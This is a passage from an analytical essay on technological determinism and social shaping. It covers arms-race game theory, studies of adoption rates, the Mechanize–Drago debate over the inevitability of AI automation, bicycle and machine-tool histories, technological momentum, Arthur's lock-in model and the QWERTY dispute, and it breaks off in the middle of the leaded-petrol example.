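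A state gets 1 more by adopting than by restraining, whether or not its rival adopts, so an enforced penalty greater than 1 removes the trap. With a penalty of 1.5, a lone adopter gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by restraining. A state whose rival has adopted would get 0.5 by adopting too and 1 by restraining. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 to have the same effect on average.

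Repetition can sometimes deter violations as a penalty would. Suppose the states face this choice every year, and each holds back until the other adopts, then adopts permanently. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is one half or more. Repetition deters violations only if they are visible and the victim is still able to respond. If a weapon let its first owner disarm everyone else, that owner would face no later losses.

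The trap also depends on the numbers. If a lone adopter got 2.5 in the original table, two states that were both holding back would have no reason to adopt. Anyone who says that competition made a technology unavoidable therefore needs to show that adopting it alone was better than mutual restraint.

### Rivalry between states since 1820

Dafoe's mechanism implies that countries should adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad tested a version of this prediction in *Technological Change and the International System*. They observe that established interests often lobby against new technology and that governments often give in, but giving in is riskier when foreign rivals are a threat. They argue that such threats are more common when power is spread evenly among many states than when a few states hold most of it.

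They measured the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they calculated the growth in units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its heaviest user began to give it up, so that a country would not seem backward for sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

To measure power, they used an existing index that averages each state's shares of the world's population, city population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. If *s* is a state's share of power and *n* is the number of states, concentration is the square root of [(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]. It equals 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when one state has all the power.

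Across 82,567 observations, a fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise of about 31% in the rate of adoption, from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. That increase shortens the time it takes for a technology's use to double from nearly 17 years to under 13. The effect was larger than those of comparable changes in democracy, war or civil war. As one would expect from Dafoe's thesis, it grew by about 20% when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are unlikely to help a country resist a threat.

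The large number of observations makes the result look more certain than it is. All countries face the same concentration of power in a given year, so the study has fewer than 200 separate values for concentration. Anything else that changed across the world in the same years could be partly responsible for the result. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the analysis with a single figure for each year, and the relationship held. In the simplest version, concentration accounted for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. They also found that changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this order in time does not prove a cause.

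Sweden's railways show how a foreign threat can change a decision. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state funding of railways, and attempts to build them with private money had failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, just before a new parliamentary session began. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications and argued that the state had to take responsibility for them. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Officers had known for years that trains could move troops, so the change came from a new sense of danger rather than a new discovery. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

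This is good evidence of forced adaptation, although the people who gave way to the pressure were members of parliament, who had resisted it for decades. It gives no support to self-directing development. Milner and Solstad looked for a link between the concentration of power and the dates when their twenty technologies were invented, and found none.

### Is the future of AI already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, combine most of these ideas into one argument. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if barriers delay it. They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, so inventions have an order that nobody designed. Independent inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, and isolated societies develop similar technologies,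 which suggests that most problems have few good solutions. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to do without it fail. They expect AI that replaces workers to offer such an advantage, so they conclude that somebody will build it.

**Simultaneous invention.** Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Merton and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

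A list of multiples cannot show how many discoveries only one person was close to making. In the 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton approached this problem by treating discovery as partly a matter of chance. If the number of people who independently make a given discovery varies at random around an average (a Poisson distribution), the ratio of triples to doubles is one third of that average. Merton's figures give an average of about 0.85. On that assumption, 43% of possible discoveries would have no discoverer in the period, 36% would have exactly one, and 21% would have two or more. The estimate is rough, because historians may miss more of some kinds than of others, but it shows that there can be a long list of multiples even if single discoveries are more common.

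The most detailed reply is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Drago agrees that people who know the same things will often take the next step at the same time, but he denies that this settles which step they take first. For example, programmers don't have to develop new ways of attacking computers before new ways of defending them. He adds that AI arrived early because of particular choices, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models when secrecy might have been more profitable. A determinist could reply, probably correctly, that others would have found the design anyway, but would then be conceding that people can alter the timing.

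**Isolated societies.** When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, both they and the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, after more than 10,000 years of separation. Evidence that Drago cites shows that people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya had raised and paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Barnett and colleagues are therefore not quite right to list the wheel among the things that distant civilizations invented independently, and neither was Coyne, who had argued against Kelly that the Americas lacked it until Europeans brought it.

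Some historians think people in Mexico did not use the wheel for transport before the conquest because they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that the Incas had llamas and that people could have pushed barrows. The llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of miles from the wheeled toys, but the point about barrows is stronger because the Aztecs moved their goods on human backs. People thought of the wheel independently on both sides of the Atlantic, but in the Americas this did not lead to wheeled transport. The cars in Mexico City today are not evidence of isolated societies converging, because wheeled transport arrived there through conquest and trade.

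Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but reply that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. They treat nuclear weapons as the real test. Drago objects that this narrows the claim from nearly all technologies to those with a decisive advantage, and that it makes the claim impossible to refute. If people give up a technology, defenders of the claim can always say that the advantage was too small. Ellul's use of "efficiency" had the same weakness.

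The two-state game suggests how to repair the claim. A technology is unavoidable if the gain from adopting it alone exceeds any penalty that others could enforce. Barnett and colleagues estimate neither quantity for AI. They also write as if people's ability to enforce agreements were fixed, but it has changed a great deal. In 1820, states had no satellites to photograph a rival's factories and no international inspectors to visit them.

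People can also change which technology has the advantage. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidized it when it could not compete with coal, and it became cheap as manufacturers gained experience. Competition then helped it spread. In the loom example, the equivalent would be paying firms to use an unprofitable loom until its makers learned to build it cheaply.

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will replace workers and not merely assist them, using room cleaning as an example. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Drago replies that tools for workers would have many more customers than systems for replacing them, so their makers might improve the tools faster, though he admits that he cannot guarantee this. If robots become good and cheap, the cleaning example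 is more convincing than Drago's reply, because firms that use robots could then outgrow firms that do not. But wages, taxes and liability laws would still affect how fast that happened, as they would with looms.

Someone who accepts a good deal of determinism can still reject the conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the comparison with a stream to argue the other side. All water should run to the lowest point, yet lakes and glaciers sit miles above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish, a religious community that restricts its use of modern machines, also still exist. How an outcome comes about can matter as much as the outcome itself. According to the essay, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process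 displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

*Water Above the Ocean* also points out that an inevitable outcome need not be a good one. Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work may have less reason to treat them well. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring great wealth and medical cures, but they argue at much greater length that automation will come than that people would share in the benefits.

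Both sides have money at stake. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users, the kind of alternative he recommends. He accuses Mechanize of calling its goal inevitable in order to recruit people, and argues that anyone who believed it was inevitable would not need to do anything. That is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that the one real choice left is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. But if that choice is real, they are responsible for how they make it, because hastening automation leaves other people less time to prepare.

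## The case that people and institutions direct technology

Competition narrows people's choice of machines, but seldom to one. A weaving firm that needs to make cloth more cheaply can often pick from several looms. Supporters of the social shaping view argue that groups with different interests and unequal power decide which designs manufacturers build and how people use them. They study particular machines closely and look for moments when a different design could have succeeded.

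### How the bicycle got its shape

In the late 1870s most British cyclists rode the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, which had a huge front wheel and a tiny rear one. The rider sat almost on top of the front wheel and pedalled it directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the machine forward by that wheel's circumference. A wheel 1.5 metres across covered about 4.7 metres per turn, while one 0.7 metres across covered only about 2.2. Riders who wanted speed therefore bought the largest wheel they could pedal.

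In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) object to conventional histories that draw a line from this machine to the modern bicycle, with failed designs branching off on either side. They argue that historians can draw the line only because they know which design won. Their approach takes a rule from studies of science, that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For machines, this means explaining both successes and failures by what people at the time wanted from each design.

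Pinch and Bijker begin with "relevant social groups". A group is relevant if a machine has the same meaning for all its members. A feature of the machine is a problem only if some group has trouble with it.

High-wheeler riders were typically young men "of means and nerve", such as clerks and schoolmasters, who rode mainly for sport. For older or less athletic people, it was a machine that could throw them over the handlebars if the front wheel hit a stone. Women were not supposed to ride it, though they could respectably use a tricycle. In 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Pinch and Bijker also include the "anti-cyclists". One touring clergyman reported that people threw stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels, especially in villages where school had just finished.

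Pinch and Bijker conclude that these groups were in effect looking at different machines. Makers who saw a "macho machine" built still higher front wheels, while those who saw an "unsafe machine" lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a fairly low front wheel and a chain to the rear one. Some of the conflicts could be resolved without redesigning the bicycle. A woman could not easily ride a high-wheeler in a skirt, but the public could solve that problem by accepting women in trousers.

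The air-filled tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop offered as a cure for vibration, helped to end the argument over bicycle design. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes on the theory, few people liked it at first, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. They changed their minds when they saw how fast it was. Slate (2014), an illustrated history of bicycle design, dates its racing victories from 1889. The next year one rider, R. J. Mecredy, used it to win every national championship for low-wheeled "safety" bicycles, and by 1893 the organizers had abandoned the championships for high-wheelers. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure by redefinition of problem", because the tyre was accepted as a way to go faster and not as the cure for vibration Dunlop had intended. Another Scotsman, William Thomson, had patented an air-filled tyre in 1845, when there were no bicycle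 races, but it failed commercially and people soon forgot it.

Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898. At the start, anyone describing such a machine had to specify its wheels, frame and drive. By the end, "safety bicycle" meant one with low wheels, a diamond-shaped frame, a chain to the rear wheel and air tyres. They suggest that the fewer details people have to add, the more settled the design is, though this is a rough measure because the number also depends on whether they are writing a patent or a handbook. Once nobody had to specify the details, it was easy to forget that they had been in dispute, which helps to explain why the result came to seem inevitable.

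But Pinch and Bijker's study shows less than some constructivists claim. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, state the theory as the claim that whatever design finally results, it could have been different. Pinch and Bijker show that cyclists had several designs to choose from in 1880, but not that any of the others could still have held the market in 1900. Good chains removed the main advantage of the high-wheel bicycle, which remained dangerous. A chain that turns the rear wheel 2.1 times for each turn of the pedals lets a 0.7-metre wheel travel about as far as the high-wheeler's giant wheel, which covers 4.7 metres.

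The air tyre was also faster, regardless of what anyone thought of it. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, a critical survey, separates strong constructivism from a mild kind. The main difference is that mild constructivists let a machine's physical properties help explain its success. The bicycle supports the mild kind, because cyclists decided that speed mattered but the tyres' physical properties determined which was faster. People still had to agree on what to measure before a race could settle anything, whereas Ellul wrote as if measurement settled everything.

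### Who chose the automatic machine tool

In an essay on the automation of metalworking after the Second World War, the historian David Noble argues that certain people develop technology for particular purposes and choose among the available alternatives. He rejects the view that technology is an outside force acting on people. He expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984).

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s a factory making a million identical parts could buy a special machine, but factories making smaller batches relied on skilled machinists, who guided the cutting tool by hand. Engineers had two main ways to automate this work. In record-playback, the machine records the movements while a machinist cuts the first part, then repeats them. In numerical control, a programmer describes the shape of the part in numbers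 and converts them into instructions for the cutting tool, so nobody has to make a first part by hand.

General Electric developed record-playback at Schenectady, New York, in 1946 and 1947. The US Air Force backed numerical control and worked on it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1949 to 1959. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of lecture notes on Noble's essay, puts the military's spending on development alone at $62 million. The early numerical control machines performed poorly and cost too much for small private firms. The designers had assumed programming would be simple because they did not realize how much machinists knew but had never written down.

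Numerical control became the dominant method anyway. Noble argues that the Air Force, not cost-conscious manufacturers, created the market for it, and that managers rejected equally promising methods because these left skilled workers in control of production. A record-playback program is recorded from a machinist's movements, so the machinist can influence how fast the work goes, whereas a numerical control program can be written in an office. A passage from Noble's book, quoted in the blog post *Your Tax Dollars at Work* (2013), describes a film the Air Force made in the mid-1960s to promote numerical control to senior managers. It opens with a manager at his desk who sketches a part and barks "Orders to the plant!" into a microphone, and computers translate his words into commands.

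Critics dispute the motive for numerical control more than its funding. One objection is that the technology had technical merits of its own. An EBSCO reference article attributes its success partly to the greater control it gave managers, but also to its ability to automate general-purpose machine tools. With record-playback, a machinist has to cut the part by hand once, and some aircraft parts have curves that are very hard to cut that way.

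The historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor, pointed out that the military and corporations wanted different things. Evidence that generals liked the idea of command from above does not show why a company bought the machines. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports both Brody's review and one by Merritt Roe Smith, who admired the book but thought it careless about chronology and too quick to set aside economic explanations.

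In December 1984, The New York Review of Books published an exchange about how numerical control had affected machinists. B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the industry, wrote that small workshops had embraced the technology because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen a workshop adopt it successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought machinists gained skill by planning the cuts as well as making them. He cited an estimate by the National Machine Tool Builders Association that about 90% of the machines were in such workshops. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, answered with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, so the association's figure was much too high. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, which meant that smaller plants had adopted numerical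 control at about the same rate. Fallows found Noble convincing on how the machines came into use, but much less convincing on the claim that they almost inevitably oppress workers.

Later results do not settle whether the Air Force backed the better method. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, an economics working paper, finds that between 1970 and 2010 labour productivity rose and production employment fell in the industries most exposed to computerized tools. This shows that the descendants of numerical control eventually raised productivity, but nobody can now test how record-playback would have done with the same funding.

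Noble's account is strongest on who paid for numerical control. The Air Force supported the technology before it could compete, much as governments later did with renewable energy. A defender of Dafoe could add that the Air Force was under pressure from the Soviet Union. That pressure helps explain why the United States wanted better ways of making aircraft, but not why it preferred machines that followed a programmer's numbers to machines that replayed a machinist's recorded movements.

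### The power to persuade

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson generalize from cases like these. They argue that people can usually develop new knowledge in several directions, and that those with the power to persuade choose the direction and largely determine who gains. This power comes partly from good arguments, but also from wealth, status and access to decision-makers.

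One of their main examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who became famous by building the Suez Canal without locks. In 1879 he persuaded a congress in Paris to support a sea-level canal through Panama too, although some of the engineers present preferred locks. His company collapsed ten years later, after perhaps 22,000 people had died, mostly of disease. The canal that the United States opened there in 1914 has locks. Lesseps's reputation gave him enough influence to put thousands of people to work on a sea-level canal in the 1880s, but he could not make it practical.

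The thesis also concerns wages. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that an employer cares about what one more worker would add, so pay does not always rise with output per worker, though economists have often expected it to. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 chairs a week, and new machines then allow 50 people to make the same number. Output per worker doubles from 10 chairs to 20, but if a fifty-first worker would add almost nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise anyone's pay. Workers gain when a technology creates new tasks for them and when they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson trace this pattern as far back as medieval agriculture.

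Whoever got their way will look persuasive afterwards, so such a theory explains a decision only if historians can show that the winners were powerful before it was made. They can show this for Lesseps, who was famous before the congress met, and for the Air Force, which already had the budget. The theory is harder to apply to the safety bicycle, which emerged from the choices of many makers and riders, none of whom could have imposed it on the others.

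### Why technology seems to act

Even if people make these decisions, technology often seems to make them. In *Technology*, the American cultural historian Leo Marx (2010) puts much of the blame for this on the word itself. Until about 1900, English speakers seldom used "technology" to mean machines and techniques themselves. They spoke of machinery or the "mechanic arts", but these terms became inadequate as large systems grew up. A railway needed locomotives, track, signals, a company with a great deal of capital, a trained workforce and standard time zones, and "technology" was vague enough to cover them all.

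This vagueness makes it easy to treat technology as a concrete thing. Leo Marx observes that people say "technology" when they mean a whole system, but picture its most visible object, such as a railway's locomotive. They then overlook the railway company and the managers who set its fares and chose its routes. Most technologies are private property, so owners, managers and officials make the important decisions about their use.

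Making "technology" or a machine the subject of an active verb adds to the confusion. Leo Marx cites a sentence that credits the cotton-picking machine with setting off the Great Migration of black farm workers from the American South to northern cities. He objects that people and their economic and political relations caused the migration, not the machine. The sentence also gets the order of events wrong. Large numbers of black southerners were already moving north during the First World War, when factories there needed workers, but manufacturers did not sell mechanical pickers in quantity until after the Second World War.

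He goes too far, though, when he writes that technology, as such, "makes nothing happen". A drought can cause a famine without any intention behind it, and a cheap mechanical picker can put people out of work in the same sense. "Society" and "capitalism" are also abstractions, and historians use both as subjects of active verbs. The argument is a good warning against careless wording, but it does not refute Ellul, who defined his own term and made claims about it that need a separate answer.

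Some people also benefit from the belief that technology directs itself. Mowshowitz (2008), in *Technology as excuse for questionable ethics*, argues that people who treat technology as an autonomous agent relieve themselves of responsibility, which makes the problems it causes harder to solve. Speer's memoirs are an extreme case. A more ordinary one is the hospital manager who tells patients that the new booking system does not allow longer appointments, although someone chose the appointment length and it could presumably be changed. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, extend the point to those who have gained wealth and power through technology. Determinism makes their choices seem inevitable, so everyone else is expected to adapt.

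Decision makers who say they had no choice but to adopt a technology may be right, even when the excuse is convenient. To judge the claim, one has to ask what would have happened to them if they had refused. A haulage firm whose rivals have all bought cheaper lorries may really have to buy them or close. The Air Force could not have said the same about numerical control, because it had an alternative and no competitor could put it out of business.

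Leo Marx warns that the belief that technology is the main force shaping the future can help make itself true, because it spares citizens the burden of making decisions and deepens their sense of political powerlessness. Winner had made a similar complaint about the neglect of technology's political side.

### People who were never in the room

Winner sided with the constructivists only up to a point. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, he called their general approach a needed corrective to naive determinism, but in 1993 he attacked their work in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*.

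One of his complaints is that a researcher who looks for the groups that took part in a dispute will miss people who had no voice in it, including those whom others deliberately kept out. Pinch and Bijker miss fewer such people than some, since they discuss women and even the boys who threw stones. But the air tyre needed rubber, and in the 1890s, as demand from tyre makers grew, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium brutally forced villagers in the Congo to gather it. Those villagers had no say in the bicycle's design and do not appear in the story of it. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a constructivist paper, also finds the idea of relevant social groups inadequate and calls for more attention to the wider society.

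Winner's other main complaint is that constructivists explain how a design won but seldom ask what it then did to communities, everyday life or people's sense of themselves. This is unfair to Noble, who cared a great deal about what happened to machinists, but it fits the bicycle study, which ends when the design settles in 1898. The omission matters because forced adaptation often starts once a design has settled. For example, a machinist looking for work in 1975 had to deal with a method that other people had chosen when he was a child.

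Dafoe's point about scale also limits what these studies can prove. Someone comparing metalworking in 1800 and 2000 would see that automation had spread through every industrial country, but might not notice the contest between two ways of programming a lathe. For a machinist in the 1950s, though, that choice could decide whether he kept control of his work.

### What remains of the three claims

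The case most weakens the claim that technology directs its own development. If Noble is even partly right, technical logic did not determine numerical control, and the claim that invention leaves no room for choice is false. The studies do not rule out a weaker claim, that some kind of safe, fast bicycle and some kind of automatic machine tool were likely to appear sooner or later, because neither shows that people could have prevented them.

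Human beings made every decision that led to computerized machine tools, yet workers still had to adapt to them. The study of these tools found that workers in the most exposed areas moved out of metal manufacturing, and that some went back to school to retrain. But union members were largely protected from the job losses, so the pressure to adapt depended on institutions as well as on the machines.

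Whether a machine operates independently is a separate question, and the machines in these studies provide little evidence on it. A numerically controlled lathe follows its program, so an investigator who wants to know why it made a particular cut can ask the programmer. Social shaping could also explain who paid for a device that selected its own actions, and why, but it would not follow that anyone had chosen those actions.

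## Momentum and lock-in: why established systems resist change

A machinist looking for work in 1975 faced an established method that engineers and managers had still been debating in 1950. Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, thought that technologies usually became harder to change in this way, and he called this growing resistance technological momentum. He compared a large system to a moving body, with its equipment and organizations as the mass, its rate of growth as the speed and its goals as the direction.

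### From explosives to petrol

Hughes worked out the idea in a 1969 article on hydrogenation in Germany. Hydrogenation means combining a substance with hydrogen. German chemists learned to do this on an industrial scale, using catalysts, high temperatures and about two hundred times normal air pressure.

In 1913 the chemical company BASF opened a plant at Oppau that combined hydrogen with nitrogen to make ammonia, mainly for fertilizer. War broke out the following year, and a British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. Ammonia could replace them, so the government helped pay for a second, much larger plant at Leuna, which started up in 1917.

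When the war ended, BASF had two enormous plants and a staff with unusual skills. Its engineers could build steel vessels that held hot hydrogen without bursting, and its chemists knew how to find a catalyst for a new reaction. Farmers still bought fertilizer, but the army no longer needed explosives, so BASF looked for other things to make by the same methods. In 1923 it began to produce methanol, an alcohol that manufacturers had previously distilled from wood. This is close to Winner's reverse adaptation, since the company chose its ends to suit the means it already had.

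Petrol came next. Before the war, the chemist Friedrich Bergius had found that coal and hydrogen react under pressure to form oil. According to *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984), this appealed to Germany because it had plenty of coal, and liquid fuels burned more cleanly, were easier to handle and held more energy than coal. In 1925 BASF became part of a new chemical giant, IG Farben, which acquired the rights to the Bergius process and began making petrol at Leuna in 1927.

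Many experts then expected the world to run short of oil. Instead, prospectors found huge new fields and the price collapsed. By 1931 making petrol cost IG Farben far more than importing it would have. The firm kept the plant open behind high import duties and looked for political support. In 1932 two of its employees visited Hitler, whose party's newspapers had been attacking the company, and he assured them he favoured synthetic fuel. In December 1933 his government signed a contract with IG Farben. The firm agreed to raise output at Leuna to about 350,000 tons a year, and the state guaranteed a price that covered its costs and a 5% return.

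Hughes argued that IG Farben's commitment to hydrogenation helped draw it into this partnership. His argument convincingly explains why the firm had a fuel plant to offer and badly wanted a customer, but not why Hitler was so keen. Hitler wanted fuel that no blockade could cut off, and he would have wanted it even if Leuna had never existed. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works with keeping Germany fighting in the Second World War. The firm's managers could also have closed the plant and accepted the loss.

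### Young systems and old ones

In his 1994 essay "Technological Momentum", Hughes argued in general terms that a technological system is both a cause and an effect of social change. Society mostly shapes the system while it is small, but the system shapes society more once it is large and complex. He concluded that social constructivism explains young systems better than technological determinism does, and that the reverse is true of mature ones.

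His best evidence for the early, open stage comes from electricity. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of the industry, attributes the industry's development to social pressures and limits as well as to what the science and materials allowed. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with Hughes, mentions small-town councils in Victorian England that held up electrification for years. By the First World War, engineers in London, Berlin and Chicago could buy much the same equipment, but London had more than sixty electricity suppliers working at dozens of different voltages, while one large company dominated each of the other two cities.

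London's untidy arrangement then acquired momentum too. Each supplier had its own customers, machinery and legal rights, and Parliament did not set up a national grid until 1926. This fits poorly with Ellul's expectation that the most efficient method would win, because momentum protected an inefficient one.

People can easily mistake a preference for momentum. *Momentum*, a short explanation of the concept, uses the American car industry as an example of a system heading for disaster because of its commitment to large vehicles, and predicts that Toyota will gain from its failure. General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, but they survived with government help. American manufacturers have since made much of their profit from pickup trucks and other large vehicles, which their customers evidently like.

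### How chance can settle a market

Hughes wrote mostly about large organizations. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that customers acting separately can become just as locked in to a technology. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he imagined people choosing between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose that people arrive one at a time and each makes a single, permanent choice between A and B. Half of them prefer A by 10 units and half prefer B by 10 units, and they arrive in random order. Every earlier adopter of an option adds 1 unit to its value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the next person faces these values:

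| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefers A** | 10 + *a* | *b* |
| **Prefers B** | *a* | 10 + *b* |

At first, people follow their own tastes. But once A leads by 11, someone who prefers B gets *b* + 11 from A and only *b* + 10 from B, and so chooses A. That raises the lead to 12, and everyone who arrives later also chooses A, so the market is locked in to A. If B gets 11 ahead instead, the market locks in to B in the same way.

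Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by 1. If the lead is *d*, the next person makes it *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of (*d* + 1)² and (*d* − 1)² is *d*² + 1. So the square of the lead grows by 1 per person on average. It starts at 0 and reaches 11² = 121 at lock-in, so lock-in takes 121 adoptions on average. This assumes that people who value both options equally, as some do when the lead is exactly 10, stick to their original preference. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* instead assumes that they choose at random, which lowers the average to about 108.

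A and B start with equal chances, but a little early luck can change the odds a great deal. When A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (11 + *d*)/22. If the first five people all prefer A, which happens one time in 32, its chance rises from 50% to 73%. If A has just locked in and the next thousand people all prefer B, they all still choose A, and its lead grows to 1,011.

Delay also makes changing course more expensive. Just after lock-in, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit would persuade someone who prefers B to choose it. A thousand adoptions later, the subsidy would have to exceed 1,001 units. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the same work, warned that small subsidies will not revive an excluded technology and that large ones can drive out the dominant one.

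The winning technology may also be worse than the losing one, even without bad luck. Suppose A is initially worth 10 units to everyone and B is worth 0, but each adopter of A raises its value by 1 unit, while each adopter of B would raise its value by 2. The first person sensibly chooses A, and so does everybody afterwards. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 110 units to the next person, but B would have been worth 200 if the same number had chosen it.

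Arthur's conclusion depends on benefits that keep growing. If they level off, both technologies may survive. Hydroelectric power even becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so other sources of electricity can share the market with it.

Arthur's simplest illustration was an island whose drivers must choose a side of the road. Once nearly all of them keep left, no driver can sensibly switch to the right alone. Sweden was in this position in 1955, when 83% of voters in a referendum chose to stay on the left, although neighbouring countries drove on the right. Parliament could make all drivers switch together, and it later decided to do so despite the vote. The whole country moved to the right on 3 September 1967.

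### The quarrel over QWERTY

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his typewriter's keys by trial and error because the typebars, the metal arms carrying the letters, kept jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but the United States had only about 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and offered an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Even so, QWERTY was becoming the industry standard by the mid-1890s.

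David's explanation begins with touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. A typewriter was of little use to an employer without someone trained on its layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to buy, and each machine bought made the training more worthwhile. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. Expectations may have helped too, since a keyboard can become the standard because buyers expect it to.

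David went on to call QWERTY the wrong system. He relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which switching to a rival keyboard patented by August Dvorak supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and restated their case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy report. Fourteen typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard had gone from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who received more training on QWERTY had gained 28%. But the Navy compared the first and last tests of the Dvorak typists, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough by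 itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cited evidence that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

Even if doubled, the QWERTY figure would still be below 75%. However, the Dvorak group started far below the speed its dexterity scores suggested, so it had unusual room to improve. The experiment therefore cannot show which keyboard is better. In 1956 Earle Strong tested both keyboards for a US government agency and found no case for retraining, though Dvorak's supporters dispute his work too.

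David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that his critics had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They assumed that markets come close to the best outcome and asked him to show a large loss, but had never shown that the loss was small. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why no insurance company with 3,000 typists had found it profitable to switch keyboards. David thought the question circular, because he was arguing that a change can be good for society without being profitable for one firm.

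David is right about the logic, but calling QWERTY the wrong system still requires evidence of a better one. Kay (2013) argues in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that the layout and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient answers to the problems of their time. That would make QWERTY less of an accident, but it wouldn't explain why people still use it. Touchscreens have no typebars, and the main reason to put Sholes's layout on them is that people already know it. The case is good evidence that past adoption can decide what people use, but not that it has left them much worse off. David conceded that keyboards are unusually stable and that most systems face disruption more often.

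### Too early to know, too late to change

Collingridge's dilemma is that people learn what a technology does only after it has become hard to change. In Arthur's model, a government would have to act before the lead reaches 11, without knowing which option is best. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct.

Leaded petrol shows how hard it can be to change an established technology. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in the United States in 1923. Manufacturers then designed more powerful engines that needed knock-resistant fuel, and refiners came to rely on lead to make it cheaply. By the 1970s evidence was growing that lead from exhausts harmed children, but removing lead from petrol meant altering cars,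 refineries and filling stations.

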